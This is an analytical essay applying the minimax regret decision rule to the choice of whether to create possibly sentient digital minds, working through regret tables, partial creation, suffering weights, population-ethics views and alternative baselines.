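# Minimax regret and the choice to create digital minds

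## The decision rule and the choice it is applied to

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing when nobody can put believable probabilities on what might happen. The chooser works out the most that each option could fall short of the best one available, and takes the option for which this figure is smallest. Economists have used the rule to study climate policy and medical treatment, and planners have used it for flood defences and waste management. Formally, it applies just as well to whether to create digital minds.

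A digital mind is a computer system with conscious experiences that can go well or badly for it. Nobody knows whether such systems are possible. If they are, building them could be a serious mistake, because their lives might be wretched. Refusing to build them could also be a serious mistake, because their lives might be very good, but only if happiness that never comes about counts as a loss. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and the result of applying minimax regret depends heavily on the answer.

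### How uncertain the welfare of a digital mind is

Much of this literature holds that a computer system's welfare matters only if the system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it, and some of its experiences feel good or bad. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, calls this good or bad feel "valence" and calls a being whose conscious experiences have it "sentient". David Chalmers has imagined conscious beings, which he calls Vulcans, that feel nothing as good or bad. On this view, nothing could go well or badly for a Vulcan, so a Vulcan made of software would not be a digital mind as the term is used here.

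Writers on the subject have mostly worried about the bad case. They call the question of how to lower the risk of making minds that suffer the problem of digital suffering. Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, points out that once one sentient program exists, running trillions more may take nothing but hardware, and their combined suffering might exceed that of factory farming by many orders of magnitude. Saad and Bradley, whose 2022 proposal Dung examines, emphasise that people have little insight into the inner workings of the systems that might be digital minds, so a program could suffer without anyone finding out. They would have developers favour whole brain emulation, which copies the functional organisation of a brain into software, because researchers could then infer what a system feels from what the same states feel like in humans. Dung agrees that this would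 be the better route to sentient AI but doubts that many developers will take it, since almost all commercially relevant AI research is unrelated to emulation.

Dung gives several reasons why nobody has a good estimate of how likely a given system is to be able to suffer. Theories of consciousness contradict one another, most are too vague to settle whether a machine is conscious, and what consciousness requires in humans may not be what it requires elsewhere. Behaviour is a weaker guide than it is with animals, which share an evolutionary history with people, and a developer can build a program that displays a supposed sign of sentience without the inner organisation that made it a sign. Settling on a probability might feel, in Dung's words, "just like randomly picking a number". But he supposes that most people would put the chance that current language models are sentient at 10% or lower,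 so the choice is not purely random. His own proposal still relies partly on expected value, with informed deliberation to help set the numbers.

McClelland is more pessimistic. He argues that any estimate of the probability that an AI is conscious has a sizeable margin of error, and that better measurement will not shrink it much because consciousness itself resists scientific explanation. This undermines policies that look cautious. A rule that protects every system above some threshold of probability is of little use if nobody can tell which systems are above it. A ban on systems whose consciousness is uncertain has a similar problem, because people disagree about how uncertain it is. For example, only some people confidently rule out consciousness in current language models. *Open strategic questions for digital minds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats the question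 as intractable in the short term. It adds that most digital minds, if there are ever any, will come after the transition to advanced AI, so the probabilities in question concern systems nobody has designed yet.

Economists call this predicament ambiguity. The chooser can list the ways the world might be but has no credible probability distribution over them. Manski (2026) uses the term in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, following Daniel Ellsberg.

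### Regret and the running example

The rule needs only a few terms. An option is something the chooser can do, and the menu is the set of options open to the chooser. A scenario is a way the world might be that the chooser does not control; decision theorists call it a state, or a state of nature. Each option has a value in each scenario, and regret comes from a subtraction:

regret of option f in scenario s = (best value on the menu in s) − (value of f in s)

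The regret of option f in scenario s is R(f, s) = max over g in M of v(g, s), minus v(f, s), where M is the menu and v(f, s) is the value of f in s. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest. Regret here means a difference in value, whether or not the chooser feels sorry.

Suppose a laboratory can create ten digital minds or none. Each life is worth +10 if the minds flourish and −4 if they suffer. These figures are illustrative and leave out the laboratory's costs and any benefit to humans.

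| Value | The minds would flourish | The minds would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Create ten minds | +100 | −40 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

An option's regret is the best value in a column minus the option's own value in that column. In the flourishing scenario, the best option is to create, worth 100. Creating has a regret of 100 − 100 = 0, and abstaining has a regret of 100 − 0 = 100. In the suffering scenario, the best option is to abstain, worth 0. Creating has a regret of 0 − (−40) = 40, and abstaining has none.

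| Regret | The minds would flourish | The minds would suffer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create ten minds | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Abstain | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The smaller of the two numbers in the last column is 40, so a chooser who follows minimax regret creates the minds.

Maximin, the older rule, selects the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of creating is −40 and the worst outcome of abstaining is 0, so a chooser who follows maximin abstains. A third chooser, who is willing to use probabilities, multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. If p is the probability of flourishing, creating has an expected value of 100p − 40(1 − p), or 140p − 40, which is above zero when p exceeds 2/7, about 29%. At p = 20%, the expected value is −12, so this chooser would abstain, while a follower of minimax regret would create.

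Policy analysis often compares an option of known value with an uncertain one. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) is about a planner who knows how much welfare the present policy yields but can only put bounds on the welfare from a proposed policy. Maximin keeps the present policy whatever the evidence, because the lower bound on the proposal is always below the known value. Likewise, a maximin chooser abstains from creating digital minds as long as suffering is among the scenarios considered, however high the value of the good case. The minimax-regret planner in that analysis chooses as though the proposal were worth the midpoint of its bounds. For the ten minds, the midpoint between −40 and +100 is +30, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining.

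The systems are conscious in both of the table's scenarios, which differ only in the valence of their experiences. A third scenario, in which the systems have no experiences, would add a column of zeros to both tables and change nothing. McClelland considers valence the tractable part of the problem, because researchers can investigate whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious without first settling whether it is. If he is right, the case for doing without probabilities is weaker for this choice than the general pessimism about AI consciousness suggests. A laboratory with decent evidence that its systems' states would mostly feel bad if the systems were conscious would want to use it, but under minimax regret such evidence counts only if it rules out a scenario or changes the values in the table.

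The menu also makes the choice all or nothing. Manski shows that when a planner can divide a population between two treatments, a planner who follows minimax regret generally does so, as a hedge against both kinds of error. The share that goes to treatment B is (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)], where U and L are the upper and lower bounds on the value of each treatment. If A is abstaining, with both bounds at 0, and B is creating, with bounds of −40 and 100, the share is 5/7, or slightly more than seven of the ten minds. Creating exactly seven gives a regret of 30 if they flourish and 28 if they suffer, and no other whole number gives a lower maximum regret. A chooser who follows maximin still creates none.

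### Where the rule came from, and why planners like it

The statistician Abraham Wald established maximin in modern decision theory. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes how Wald developed a general theory of decisions based on data, culminating in a treatise of 1950. Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951. According to Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Savage objected that looking only at the worst case was too pessimistic, and he suggested what became minimax regret, a rule for picking an option that does tolerably well in every case.

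In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor gave axioms for both rules. An axiom here is a condition that any sensible method of choice should meet, and Milnor looked for sets of axioms that only one rule satisfies. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, list the conditions that the two rules share. For example, an option that is better in every scenario must rank higher, and the names of the options and scenarios must make no difference. Another shared condition, column duplication, requires that the ranking stay the same when a scenario is listed twice. Giving every scenario equal weight violates this condition. If the laboratory's table listed the suffering scenario three times, under three descriptions, equal weighting would give creating an average of (100 − 120)/4 = −5 and reverse the choice, while the largest regrets would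 still be 40 and 100. Maximin and minimax regret differ mainly in that maximin satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition on how a ranking may respond to added options, while minimax regret satisfies only a weaker version of it.

Puppe and Schlag also found a gap in this axiomatic justification, and it affects the example of the ten minds. Milnor assumed that the same range of outcomes is possible in every scenario. Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms still single out each rule if the ranges overlap at more than a single point. In their example of a one-point overlap, a safe option yields 1 in both scenarios, a risky one yields 0 in one and 20 in the other, and no other outcomes are possible. The axioms then permit either ranking. The digital minds table has the same structure, with outcomes from 0 to 100 in one scenario and from −40 to 0 in the other. If those were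 the only possible outcomes, Milnor's axioms would not favor either creating or abstaining. Assuming that an outcome slightly above 0 could occur in the suffering scenario is enough to close the gap, even if no available option leads to it. The axioms therefore support the rule here only with an assumption about possible outcomes that is not in the table.

In practice, few people adopt minimax regret because of the axioms. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022), a paper on energy infrastructure that is critical of the rule, gives two reasons for its popularity among planners, some of whom call it "least worst regret". The first is that a public body whose decisions determine whether private firms succeed or fail wants a clear-cut method that nobody can suspect of favouritism, and people can argue over probabilities. The second is that minimax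 regret avoids a problem faced by planners who look only at worst outcomes. If one scenario goes badly whatever they do, such planners will choose whatever is least bad in that scenario, even if the difference is tiny and the choice gives up large gains in every other scenario.

The laboratory's choice shows how this happens. Suppose there is a third scenario, a war that destroys nearly everything, in which abstaining is worth −1,000 and creating −999. The maximin chooser, who abstained before, now creates to gain a single unit. In the war, the regrets are 1 for abstaining and 0 for creating, so the largest regrets stay at 100 and 40 and the war doesn't affect the minimax regret choice. Anderson and Zachary's example is the possible conversion of British homes to hydrogen heating. The conversion would cost a great deal whether or not anyone built more power stations, so a planner deciding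 about power stations does better to compare costs within each scenario.

Anderson and Zachary also ran a small numerical test, drawing costs at random for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Minimizing the worst cost gave an expected cost of 12/35, about 0.343, while minimizing the worst regret gave about 0.329, around 4% lower. This is weak evidence about choices whose stakes are as lopsided as those of digital minds.

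Researchers who train AI agents have used the same property. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe a training method in which one program picks practice levels for another. Picking levels by regret avoids those where even the best policy would fail, which the program would tend to pick if it looked for the learner's worst scores. They also found a weakness in the rule, which is that once the largest regret can fall no further, it does not distinguish between policies that differ a good deal on all the other levels.

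Manski, an economist who helped revive the rule, gives a more general reason for it. An option's maximum regret is the most that a chooser can lose by not knowing the true scenario. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) explains that an option with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every scenario. The rule also avoids the "ultra-pessimism" of maximin. In Manski's work on climate policy with Sanstad and DeCanio, the scenarios are rival climate models, and the planner chooses a policy without first picking a model, because none has proved to be the best. Theories of consciousness are in much the same position, since none of them has proved to be the best either.

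### What the rule takes as given

The values in the table come from the chooser's preferences, which Dominitz and Manski state that decision theory takes as given, even when observers find them unethical. The dispute over digital minds is about those preferences. It divides two families of views in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. Totalism holds that an outcome is better the greater its total welfare, so adding a good life makes it better. Person-affecting views hold that welfare matters only through its effects on particular individuals, which usually implies that failing to create a happy being wrongs nobody. The +100 in the running example is totalist because it sums welfare over ten lives that may never begin. Economists also add up individual welfare, but in a medical example the patients exist whichever treatment they get.

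No published work seems to apply minimax regret to the creation of digital minds. Dominitz and Manski write about missing data, though their paper's title suggests it might apply the rule to digital minds. They ask whether AI systems are on course to outperform people at drawing conclusions when some of the evidence is unobservable, and they see no sign of it so far. Anyone who wants the argument has to combine the rule from economics and statistics, the value of possible lives from population ethics, and the scenarios from the philosophy of AI consciousness. These parts need adapting before they fit together. For example, McClelland's downsides of too much caution include wasted resources and the benefits of AI progress that other beings would miss, but not the happiness that unbuilt minds would have had. That lost happiness accounts for the entire regret of 100 assigned to abstaining in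 the regret table.

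## The totalist case: forgone flourishing as a loss

A totalist can defend the regret of 100 for abstaining with a short argument:

1. Adding good lives makes the world better.
2. Digital minds could have very good lives, and there could be a vast number of them.
3. Regret measures how far an option falls short of the best available outcome, and good left undone adds to the shortfall just as harm does.
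4. Abstaining therefore risks a vast regret. If the possible gain from creating is larger than the possible loss, minimax regret selects creating.

The argument requires only that flourishing is possible, even if unlikely, and that there is more to gain in the good case than to lose in the bad one.

### How many good lives are at stake

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many good lives never happen because humanity has not yet settled the space around it. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. He borrows an estimate that advanced nanotechnology could use each star's resources to perform 10⁴² computer operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ per second, so each star could run about 10²⁵ simulated people, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each person lives about a century, a century of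 delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second.

Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans alone, for readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer. With ten billion people around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives per second. The digital population is about a thousand trillion times larger, so on these figures digital minds make up almost everything a totalist stands to lose.

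These numbers belong in the flourishing column of the table. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since people commonly think present lives are worth living and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide decent conditions. A laboratory that cannot tell whether its systems would be happy or miserable is not justified in making that assumption.

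Someone who isn't a utilitarian can still accept that added lives matter. Bostrom's argument works for people who value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as they don't discount one individual's good because many others enjoy the same or because it comes later. Neither condition has to hold perfectly. If variety is part of what matters and each extra life adds less of it, the total of the other goods may still grow with the number of lives. People who think an uncreated being loses nothing will reject the premise that added lives matter.

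According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers now typically use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion into space, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from delay. The newer meaning fits the choice about digital minds better, because a totalist would consider a civilization's expansion badly flawed if it spread through the galaxy without ever creating digital minds.

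The value of each life matters as well as the number of lives. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a mind that gets far more welfare than a human would from the same resources, and they list nine ways in which one could come about. Developers can copy software quickly. Running a digital mind will probably cost less than keeping a human body alive. On fast enough hardware, a mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers could leave out boredom and tolerance, which weaken human pleasures over time. On theories that equate welfare with getting what one wants, developers could even build minds with wishes that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that somebody press a certain red button at least once.

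Most of these routes multiply misery as much as happiness. If the laboratory made ten million minds instead of ten, the values in the table would be +100 million and −40 million. Both regrets would be a million times larger, so the choice would be the same. Bostrom's enormous numbers therefore make the decision more important but don't change it, unless the scale differs between the scenarios. It might differ, for example, if developers would make many more copies of a happy mind than of a miserable one.

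The choice under minimax regret depends on how good the good case is compared with how bad the bad case is. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary argument about this comparison. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or sex act affects those chances as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Designers of digital minds would not face this pressure, and could make minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst torments. This removes one reason to expect suffering to be stronger than pleasure, but it supports only equal figures, such as +10 and −10 per mind, at which minimax regret is indifferent. The running example uses +10 and −4, which assumes that the good case is better than the bad case is bad. One could defend this assumption by saying that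 developers would aim at happiness and cause misery only by accident, though a company that builds systems to be useful may aim at neither.

### Why good left undone counts as regret

Regret, as defined here, is a difference in value, so it automatically includes missed goods, which greatly affects which problems look serious. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, similarly measures each future as a percentage of the best feasible one. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and its future if it survives will be 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival is then worth 2% of the best feasible future (20 percentage points multiplied by 10%). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives is worth 72%, or 36 times as much. MacAskill uses probabilities, so this isn't minimax regret, but most of the loss measured against his benchmark also consists of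 good things that nobody ever gets to have.

A different definition of regret would reverse the laboratory's choice. In *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, Bonanno (2021) assumes that choosers feel regret only if they learn that another option would have been better. A laboratory that abstains observes an outcome of 0 in both scenarios, so it never learns whether creating would have been better or worse, and its regret under this definition is zero. A laboratory that creates the minds and finds them suffering knows that abstaining would have been better by 40. The largest regrets are then 40 for creating and 0 for abstaining, so the rule selects abstaining.

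Bonanno reviews experiments suggesting that people choose this way. In one by Larrick and Boles, job recruits negotiated a signing bonus. Recruits who would learn the value of their best alternative only if the negotiation failed were more likely to accept a low offer, which meant they didn't find out.

For a totalist, this is a fact about psychology with no bearing on value. Ten happy lives are worth the same whether or not anyone learns that they were possible. Manski's defence of the rule also concerns the loss itself, since he argues that maximum regret is the most a chooser can lose by not knowing the true scenario. Defining regret in terms of value is better for a moral question, because otherwise a chooser could reduce regret by avoiding information.

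### When the rule selects creating

Creating the minds is worth g if they flourish and −l if they suffer, where g and l are positive and finite. Abstaining is worth 0 either way. The same subtraction as in the regret table gives a largest regret of l for creating and g for abstaining, so the rule selects creating exactly when g is greater than l.

Effects on humans can go into the same sum. Shulman and Bostrom attribute to Nicholas Agar the argument that people have reason not to create such minds because the minds would have a dominant claim to scarce resources. If the ten minds flourished but left humans worse off by 60, g would fall to 40 and the rule would rank creating them and not creating them equally.

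A simpler rule leads to the same condition. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best values. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) presents this as a method for people whose evidence is too sparse to assign probabilities. If the worst case gets weight α, the score for creating the minds is (1 − α)g − αl, and the score for abstaining is 0. When α is one half, the score for creating them is (g − l)/2, which is positive exactly when g is greater than l. For the ten minds, this score is 30, the midpoint found earlier.

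The match also holds with more than two scenarios. When abstaining is the only alternative to creation and is worth 0 in every scenario, the largest regret of abstaining comes from creation's best case and the largest regret of creating comes from its worst case, regardless of the cases in between. Minimax regret is therefore equivalent to weighting the best and worst cases equally in such a choice. Under the Hurwicz rule, abstaining from creating the ten minds is the better option only if the worst case gets more than 5/7 of the weight, about 71%.

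Both rules can also ignore improvements in scenarios between the best and the worst. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* points out that two options with the same best and worst values always tie under the Hurwicz rule, even if one is better in some other scenario and worse in none. Suppose the laboratory has two designs. Each is worth +100 in the best scenario and −40 in the worst, but in a middle scenario the first is worth +20 and the second +50. Both get a Hurwicz score of 30. Their largest regrets also tie at 40, because the first design's regret in the middle scenario is only 30. The post's solution is to give some weight to every position in the ranking from worst to best, which would favour the second design. Minimax regret needs a tie-breaker to reach the same result, as Beukman and colleagues found when they used regret to choose training levels.

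### Creating some of the minds

A laboratory that can vary the number of minds has a way to lower its largest regret. Suppose it creates a share x of the planned population, and value rises in proportion to numbers. If the minds would flourish, it gets xg and misses (1 − x)g. If they would suffer, its regret is xl. Raising x lowers the first regret and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

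(1 − x)g = xl, which gives x = g/(g + l)

In the running example, this share is the 5/7 given earlier, or about 71%. At that share, the regret in either scenario is gl/(g + l) = 4,000/140, or about 28.6, compared with 40 for creating all ten.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, applies the formula to schooling. In his example, pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school under the existing curriculum, and the average under a new programme could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The share of pupils who should get the new programme is (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0), or 32.5%.

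Manski compares this to an investor who holds both stocks and bonds. He also imagines a disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments, one of which works, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives each treatment to half the population, half will certainly live. If it gives everyone the same treatment, all will live or all will die. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. The same goes for digital minds. Creating seven avoids the largest errors but guarantees some error, either three happy lives too few or seven wretched lives too many.

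One objection to dividing patients is that identical people get different treatments. Manski replies that they had equal chances beforehand, and notes that society accepts random tax audits and once accepted a draft lottery. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, returns to the possible preference for equal treatment. The objection has little force against the laboratory, because all seven minds that exist get the same treatment and the three it did not create are not particular individuals.

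Proportional value is a bigger assumption. Manski (2009, *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*) shows that minimax regret still divides the population in a large class of problems where welfare is not linear, but the share changes. For example, suppose each additional happy mind adds less value, so that a share x of them is worth 100√x, while total suffering still grows in proportion to x. The two regrets are then equal at a share of about 59%, and the laboratory would create six minds instead of seven.

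Sometimes a partial choice isn't available. Manski's example is carbon emissions. Governments can apply different rules to different emitters, but all emitters share one climate, so the effects of a rule spread beyond the group it applies to. Digital minds might pose a similar problem because they are so easy to copy. If the seven minds could copy themselves, or if other people could copy them, the laboratory would be choosing whether digital minds exist at all rather than choosing a 70% share, and the all-or-nothing table would be the right one.

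Shulman and Bostrom also recommend a division, in their case of resources. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% and humans got 0.01%, a total utilitarian would find the result about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could produce so much wealth. This division hedges between the two groups' interests and between moral views, and it assumes that the digital minds would do well.

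### Is a missed gain as bad as a suffered loss?

The condition g > l treats equal amounts of forgone happiness and actual suffering as equally important, though many people would not. If each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, the largest regret of creating the ten minds becomes 40w, while that of abstaining stays at 100, so the rule selects abstaining once w is above 2.5. The table gives the results for several weights. Its last two columns assume that the laboratory can create any share of the minds.

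| Weight on suffering | Weighted loss if all ten suffer | All-or-nothing choice | Share created | Largest regret at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Create | 71% | 28.6 |
| 2.5 | 100 | Tie | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | 160 | Abstain | 38% | 61.5 |
| 10 | 400 | Abstain | 20% | 80 |

Some people whose main concern is not suffering also support weights above 2.5. MacAskill, whose series is about making good futures better, estimates in draft work that moral uncertainty should lead people to give bad things roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of good things. He still suspects that capturing the upside generally deserves higher priority than preventing vast suffering, partly because he expects people to create bad things less often than they pass up chances to create good ones, and partly because it is hard to find practical ways to reduce the risk of vast suffering. Minimax regret doesn't use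 probabilities, so the first reason has no effect on its result. Under this rule, a laboratory that used MacAskill's weights would abstain when facing the all-or-nothing choice.

However, when the laboratory can choose how many minds to create, no finite weight reduces the share it creates to zero. Even at a weight of 10, it creates two of the ten. Someone who thinks it is never worth risking miserable beings to create happy ones needs a different kind of view.

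Ajantaival (2024), writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, defends such a view. He uses the name "minimalist axiologies" for a group of theories about what makes outcomes better or worse. On these theories, an outcome is better the less it contains of some bad thing, such as suffering. Happiness has no independent value that could make up for suffering elsewhere, so the best possible outcome is the absence of suffering. If the ten minds flourish, the entry for creating them is therefore 0 instead of +100. Abstaining then has no regret in either scenario, while creating them still has a maximum regret of 40. The rule selects abstaining, and the share created is zero.

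He mainly argues against what he calls the offsetting premise, the assumption that enough good can always make up for any amount of bad. He argues that major defenders of views that rely on this premise have not defended it comprehensively. The premise implies that a life with long stretches of unbearable agony can be better than a completely untroubled one, if it also contains enough pleasure. A version of this problem can also involve separate individuals. In the running example, suppose the laboratory could create its ten happy minds only by also creating an eleventh with a welfare of −99. The total would be +1, and a totalist would have to say that this was better than creating nobody.

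Minimalists can still value digital minds for what they do for others, and Ajantaival stresses that lives can have great worth by reducing problems. If ten flourishing minds would prevent 50 units of human suffering, the good case would be +50 on a minimalist view. Since 50 is greater than 40, the rule would select creating them. The minds' own happiness would contribute nothing to this result.

A totalist can reply that the figures in the table already include intensity. If the worst torments are far more intense than the best joys, the entry for the bad life should be −25 or −100 instead of −4, and weighting it again would count intensity twice. Shulman and Bostrom's evolutionary argument supports this reply, because intuitions about the special importance of agony come from a species whose pains may well be more intense than its pleasures. This is a good reply to anyone who multiplies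 by 4 merely because agony is so intense, but it doesn't answer Ajantaival, who denies that pleasure belongs on the same scale.

Totalists can also point out that people often accept pain for the sake of later pleasure. Ajantaival thinks minimalist views can explain the trade-offs people endorse on reflection without the premise that pleasure can offset pain. Pleasures often relieve something, such as stress or loneliness, and people may accept the pain for that relief. A harder problem for minimalists is that, on their views, an empty world seems better than a blissful one that contains a single headache. Ajantaival argues that other consequentialist theories focused on experience also have troubling implications about ending the world. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which super-beneficiaries already exist and humans are no longer useful to them. On a simple utilitarian view, people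 ought then to hand over all their resources and let humanity perish. Both sides' theories have troubling implications, and a laboratory that picks a weight for its table is taking a position in this dispute.

A chooser can also adopt a critical-level view, on which a life's value is its welfare minus some positive threshold, the critical level. One motive for this view is to avoid the conclusion that a huge population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. With a critical level of c, each flourishing mind contributes 10 − c and each suffering mind contributes −4 − c. Creating all ten is worth 100 − 10c if they flourish and −40 − 10c if they suffer. Under minimax regret, creating them is the better choice if 100 − 10c is greater than 40 + 10c, or equivalently if c is below 3.

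The critical level shrinks the gain from creation and enlarges the loss. If the laboratory can vary the number of minds, the share it creates is (10 − c)/14, which is 50% at a critical level of 3 and zero at 10. A high enough critical level therefore rules out creation, whereas a suffering weight does not. But at a critical level of 3, a life with a welfare of +2 contributes −1, and a life of −4 contributes −7. Creating ten mildly happy minds would then be worse than creating one miserable mind, which is hard to believe. A totalist avoids this by setting the critical level at zero.

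### Is the rule still cautious?

Minimax regret does not require good evidence that digital minds would be all right before anyone builds them, though people who want caution usually do. Manski observes that planners commonly put the burden of proof on a new treatment, keeping the old one unless there is considerable evidence that the new one is better. This gives more weight to wrongly adopting something new than to wrongly rejecting it, and he sees no intrinsic reason for a planner to do so. For digital minds there is a possible reason, because wrongly creating them would produce victims and wrongly abstaining would not. Totalists and their critics disagree about whether that difference matters.

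Even without any moral asymmetry, weighting the best and worst cases equally is not what people ordinarily mean by caution. Tran, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Decision Making Under Interval Uncertainty*, note that a Hurwicz chooser with a weight of one half values an unknown amount between −1 and +1 the same as a guaranteed 0, whereas a risk-averse person would prefer the guaranteed 0. The laboratory can also choose a guaranteed 0, but under the rule it gives that up for a chance of +100 and a risk of −40.

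Totalists may answer that abstaining is not safe either. Shulman and Bostrom write that many views that value good new lives would regard a failure to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of the future's value. If both errors are catastrophes, advice to avoid catastrophe doesn't favour either option. Bostrom does recommend caution, but his argument relies on probabilities. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculates that reducing the risk of losing the future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so someone who follows it can use Bostrom's figures for what is at stake but not this calculation.

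People agree more about preventing misery. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humanity can thrive without producing extremely bad lives, and that avoiding such lives is very important to total utilitarians and many others. They would include measures against the efficient production of suffering in a consensus policy, even if humans had to make some sacrifices.

Minimax regret supports safeguards up to a point. Suppose the laboratory can add safeguards that lower the value of the flourishing case from 100 to 85 and halve the loss in the suffering case from 40 to 20. The safeguarded option has regrets of 15 and 20, while creating the minds without safeguards has a largest regret of 40, so minimax regret favors the safeguards. Maximizing expected value can favor omitting them. For a chooser who thinks flourishing is 90% likely, the expected value is 86 without safeguards and 74.5 with them. But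 if the only safeguards available eliminated the suffering completely and reduced the value of the flourishing case to 55, minimax regret would require the laboratory to reject them, because the largest regret would be 45 with safeguards and 40 without.

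## How the verdict changes with the baseline

Abstaining has a regret of 100 if the minds would flourish, because regret compares it with the best thing the laboratory could have done. The laboratory could instead use a different baseline, the outcome from which it measures its losses, such as what would have happened anyway, the worst thing it could have done, or an ideal that nobody knows how to build. Changing the baseline may change the choice, even if the values stay at +100 and −40 for creating ten minds and 0 for abstaining.

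Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, show that several rules for choosing without probabilities differ only in their baselines. If b(s) is the value of the baseline in scenario s, and v(f, s) is the value of option f, then

loss of option f in scenario s = b(s) − v(f, s)

and the chooser takes the option whose largest loss is smallest. A negative loss is a gain over the baseline. When b(s) is the value of the best option in each scenario, the loss is regret and the rule is minimax regret. When b(s) is 0 everywhere, or any other constant, the rule is maximin.

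For the ten minds, let F be the flourishing scenario and S the suffering scenario. Creating has losses of b(F) − 100 and b(S) + 40, and abstaining has losses of b(F) and b(S). If b(F) is more than 40 above b(S), abstaining's loss of b(F) is larger than both of creating's losses. If the gap is less than 40, creating's loss of b(S) + 40 is larger than both of abstaining's. The rule therefore selects creating exactly when

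b(F) − b(S) > 40

The baseline changes how much each scenario counts, but the gap between the two options stays at 100 in one scenario and 40 in the other. Raising the baseline in the flourishing scenario makes missed happiness more likely to be the largest loss, and raising it in the suffering scenario does the same for misery.

| Baseline | Its value if the minds flourish | Its value if they suffer | Largest loss from creating | Largest loss from abstaining | Choice |
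|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available option | 100 | 0 | 40 | 100 | Create |
| Default of abstaining | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | Abstain |
| Default of creating | 100 | −40 | 0 | 100 | Create |
| Mean or median of the menu | 50 | −20 | 20 | 50 | Create |
| Worst available option | 0 | −40 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Ideal worth 100 either way | 100 | 100 | 140 | 100 | Abstain |

### The average option

A planner who expects others to judge the result against typical performance might use the mean or median value of the options as the baseline. Anderson and Zachary define both variants of regret. With two options, the mean and median are both halfway between the two values, so the worse option in a scenario falls short of the baseline by half the gap between the options. The largest losses are then 20 and 50 instead of 40 and 100, and the laboratory still creates the minds.

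A median baseline gives strange results with three options. Suppose the laboratory can create no minds, one or ten. The median value is 10 if the minds flourish and −4 if they suffer, the same as the value of creating one mind. Creating one mind therefore has no loss in either scenario, and the rule selects it. The rule would select nine minds if that were the middle option, because a median baseline makes the middle option the default when the options are ordered by size.

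### A fixed default

When the baseline is a particular option d, the default, b(s) equals v(d, s), so the default has zero loss in every scenario. Another option can replace it only if its loss is negative in every scenario, meaning that it is better than the default however things turn out. Neither creating nor abstaining can replace the other this way, because creating isn't better in the suffering scenario and abstaining isn't better in the flourishing scenario. A laboratory therefore keeps whichever of the two is its default.

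The sizes of the gains and losses make no difference to either result. If the default is to abstain, the laboratory would refuse to create minds worth +1 billion in the good case and −1 in the bad one, and if the default is to create, it would go ahead with minds worth +1 in the good case and −1 billion in the bad one. The laboratory also no longer makes the partial choice that minimax regret recommends. It creates however many minds the default specifies, whether that is three or seven.

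*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that, when choosing who gets a treatment, the best rule relative to a baseline policy is to keep the baseline if the range of possible effects includes zero. The possible effects of creating the ten minds range from −40 to +100, which includes zero.

The baseline also affects how optimistic a chooser is about a treatment's effect. In *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021), a chooser who starts from treating nobody and wants the largest guaranteed improvement considers only the worst possible effect, while minimax regret uses the midpoint between the worst and best effects. By the same reasoning, a chooser who starts from treating everybody considers only the best possible effect, so minimax regret is halfway between the two.

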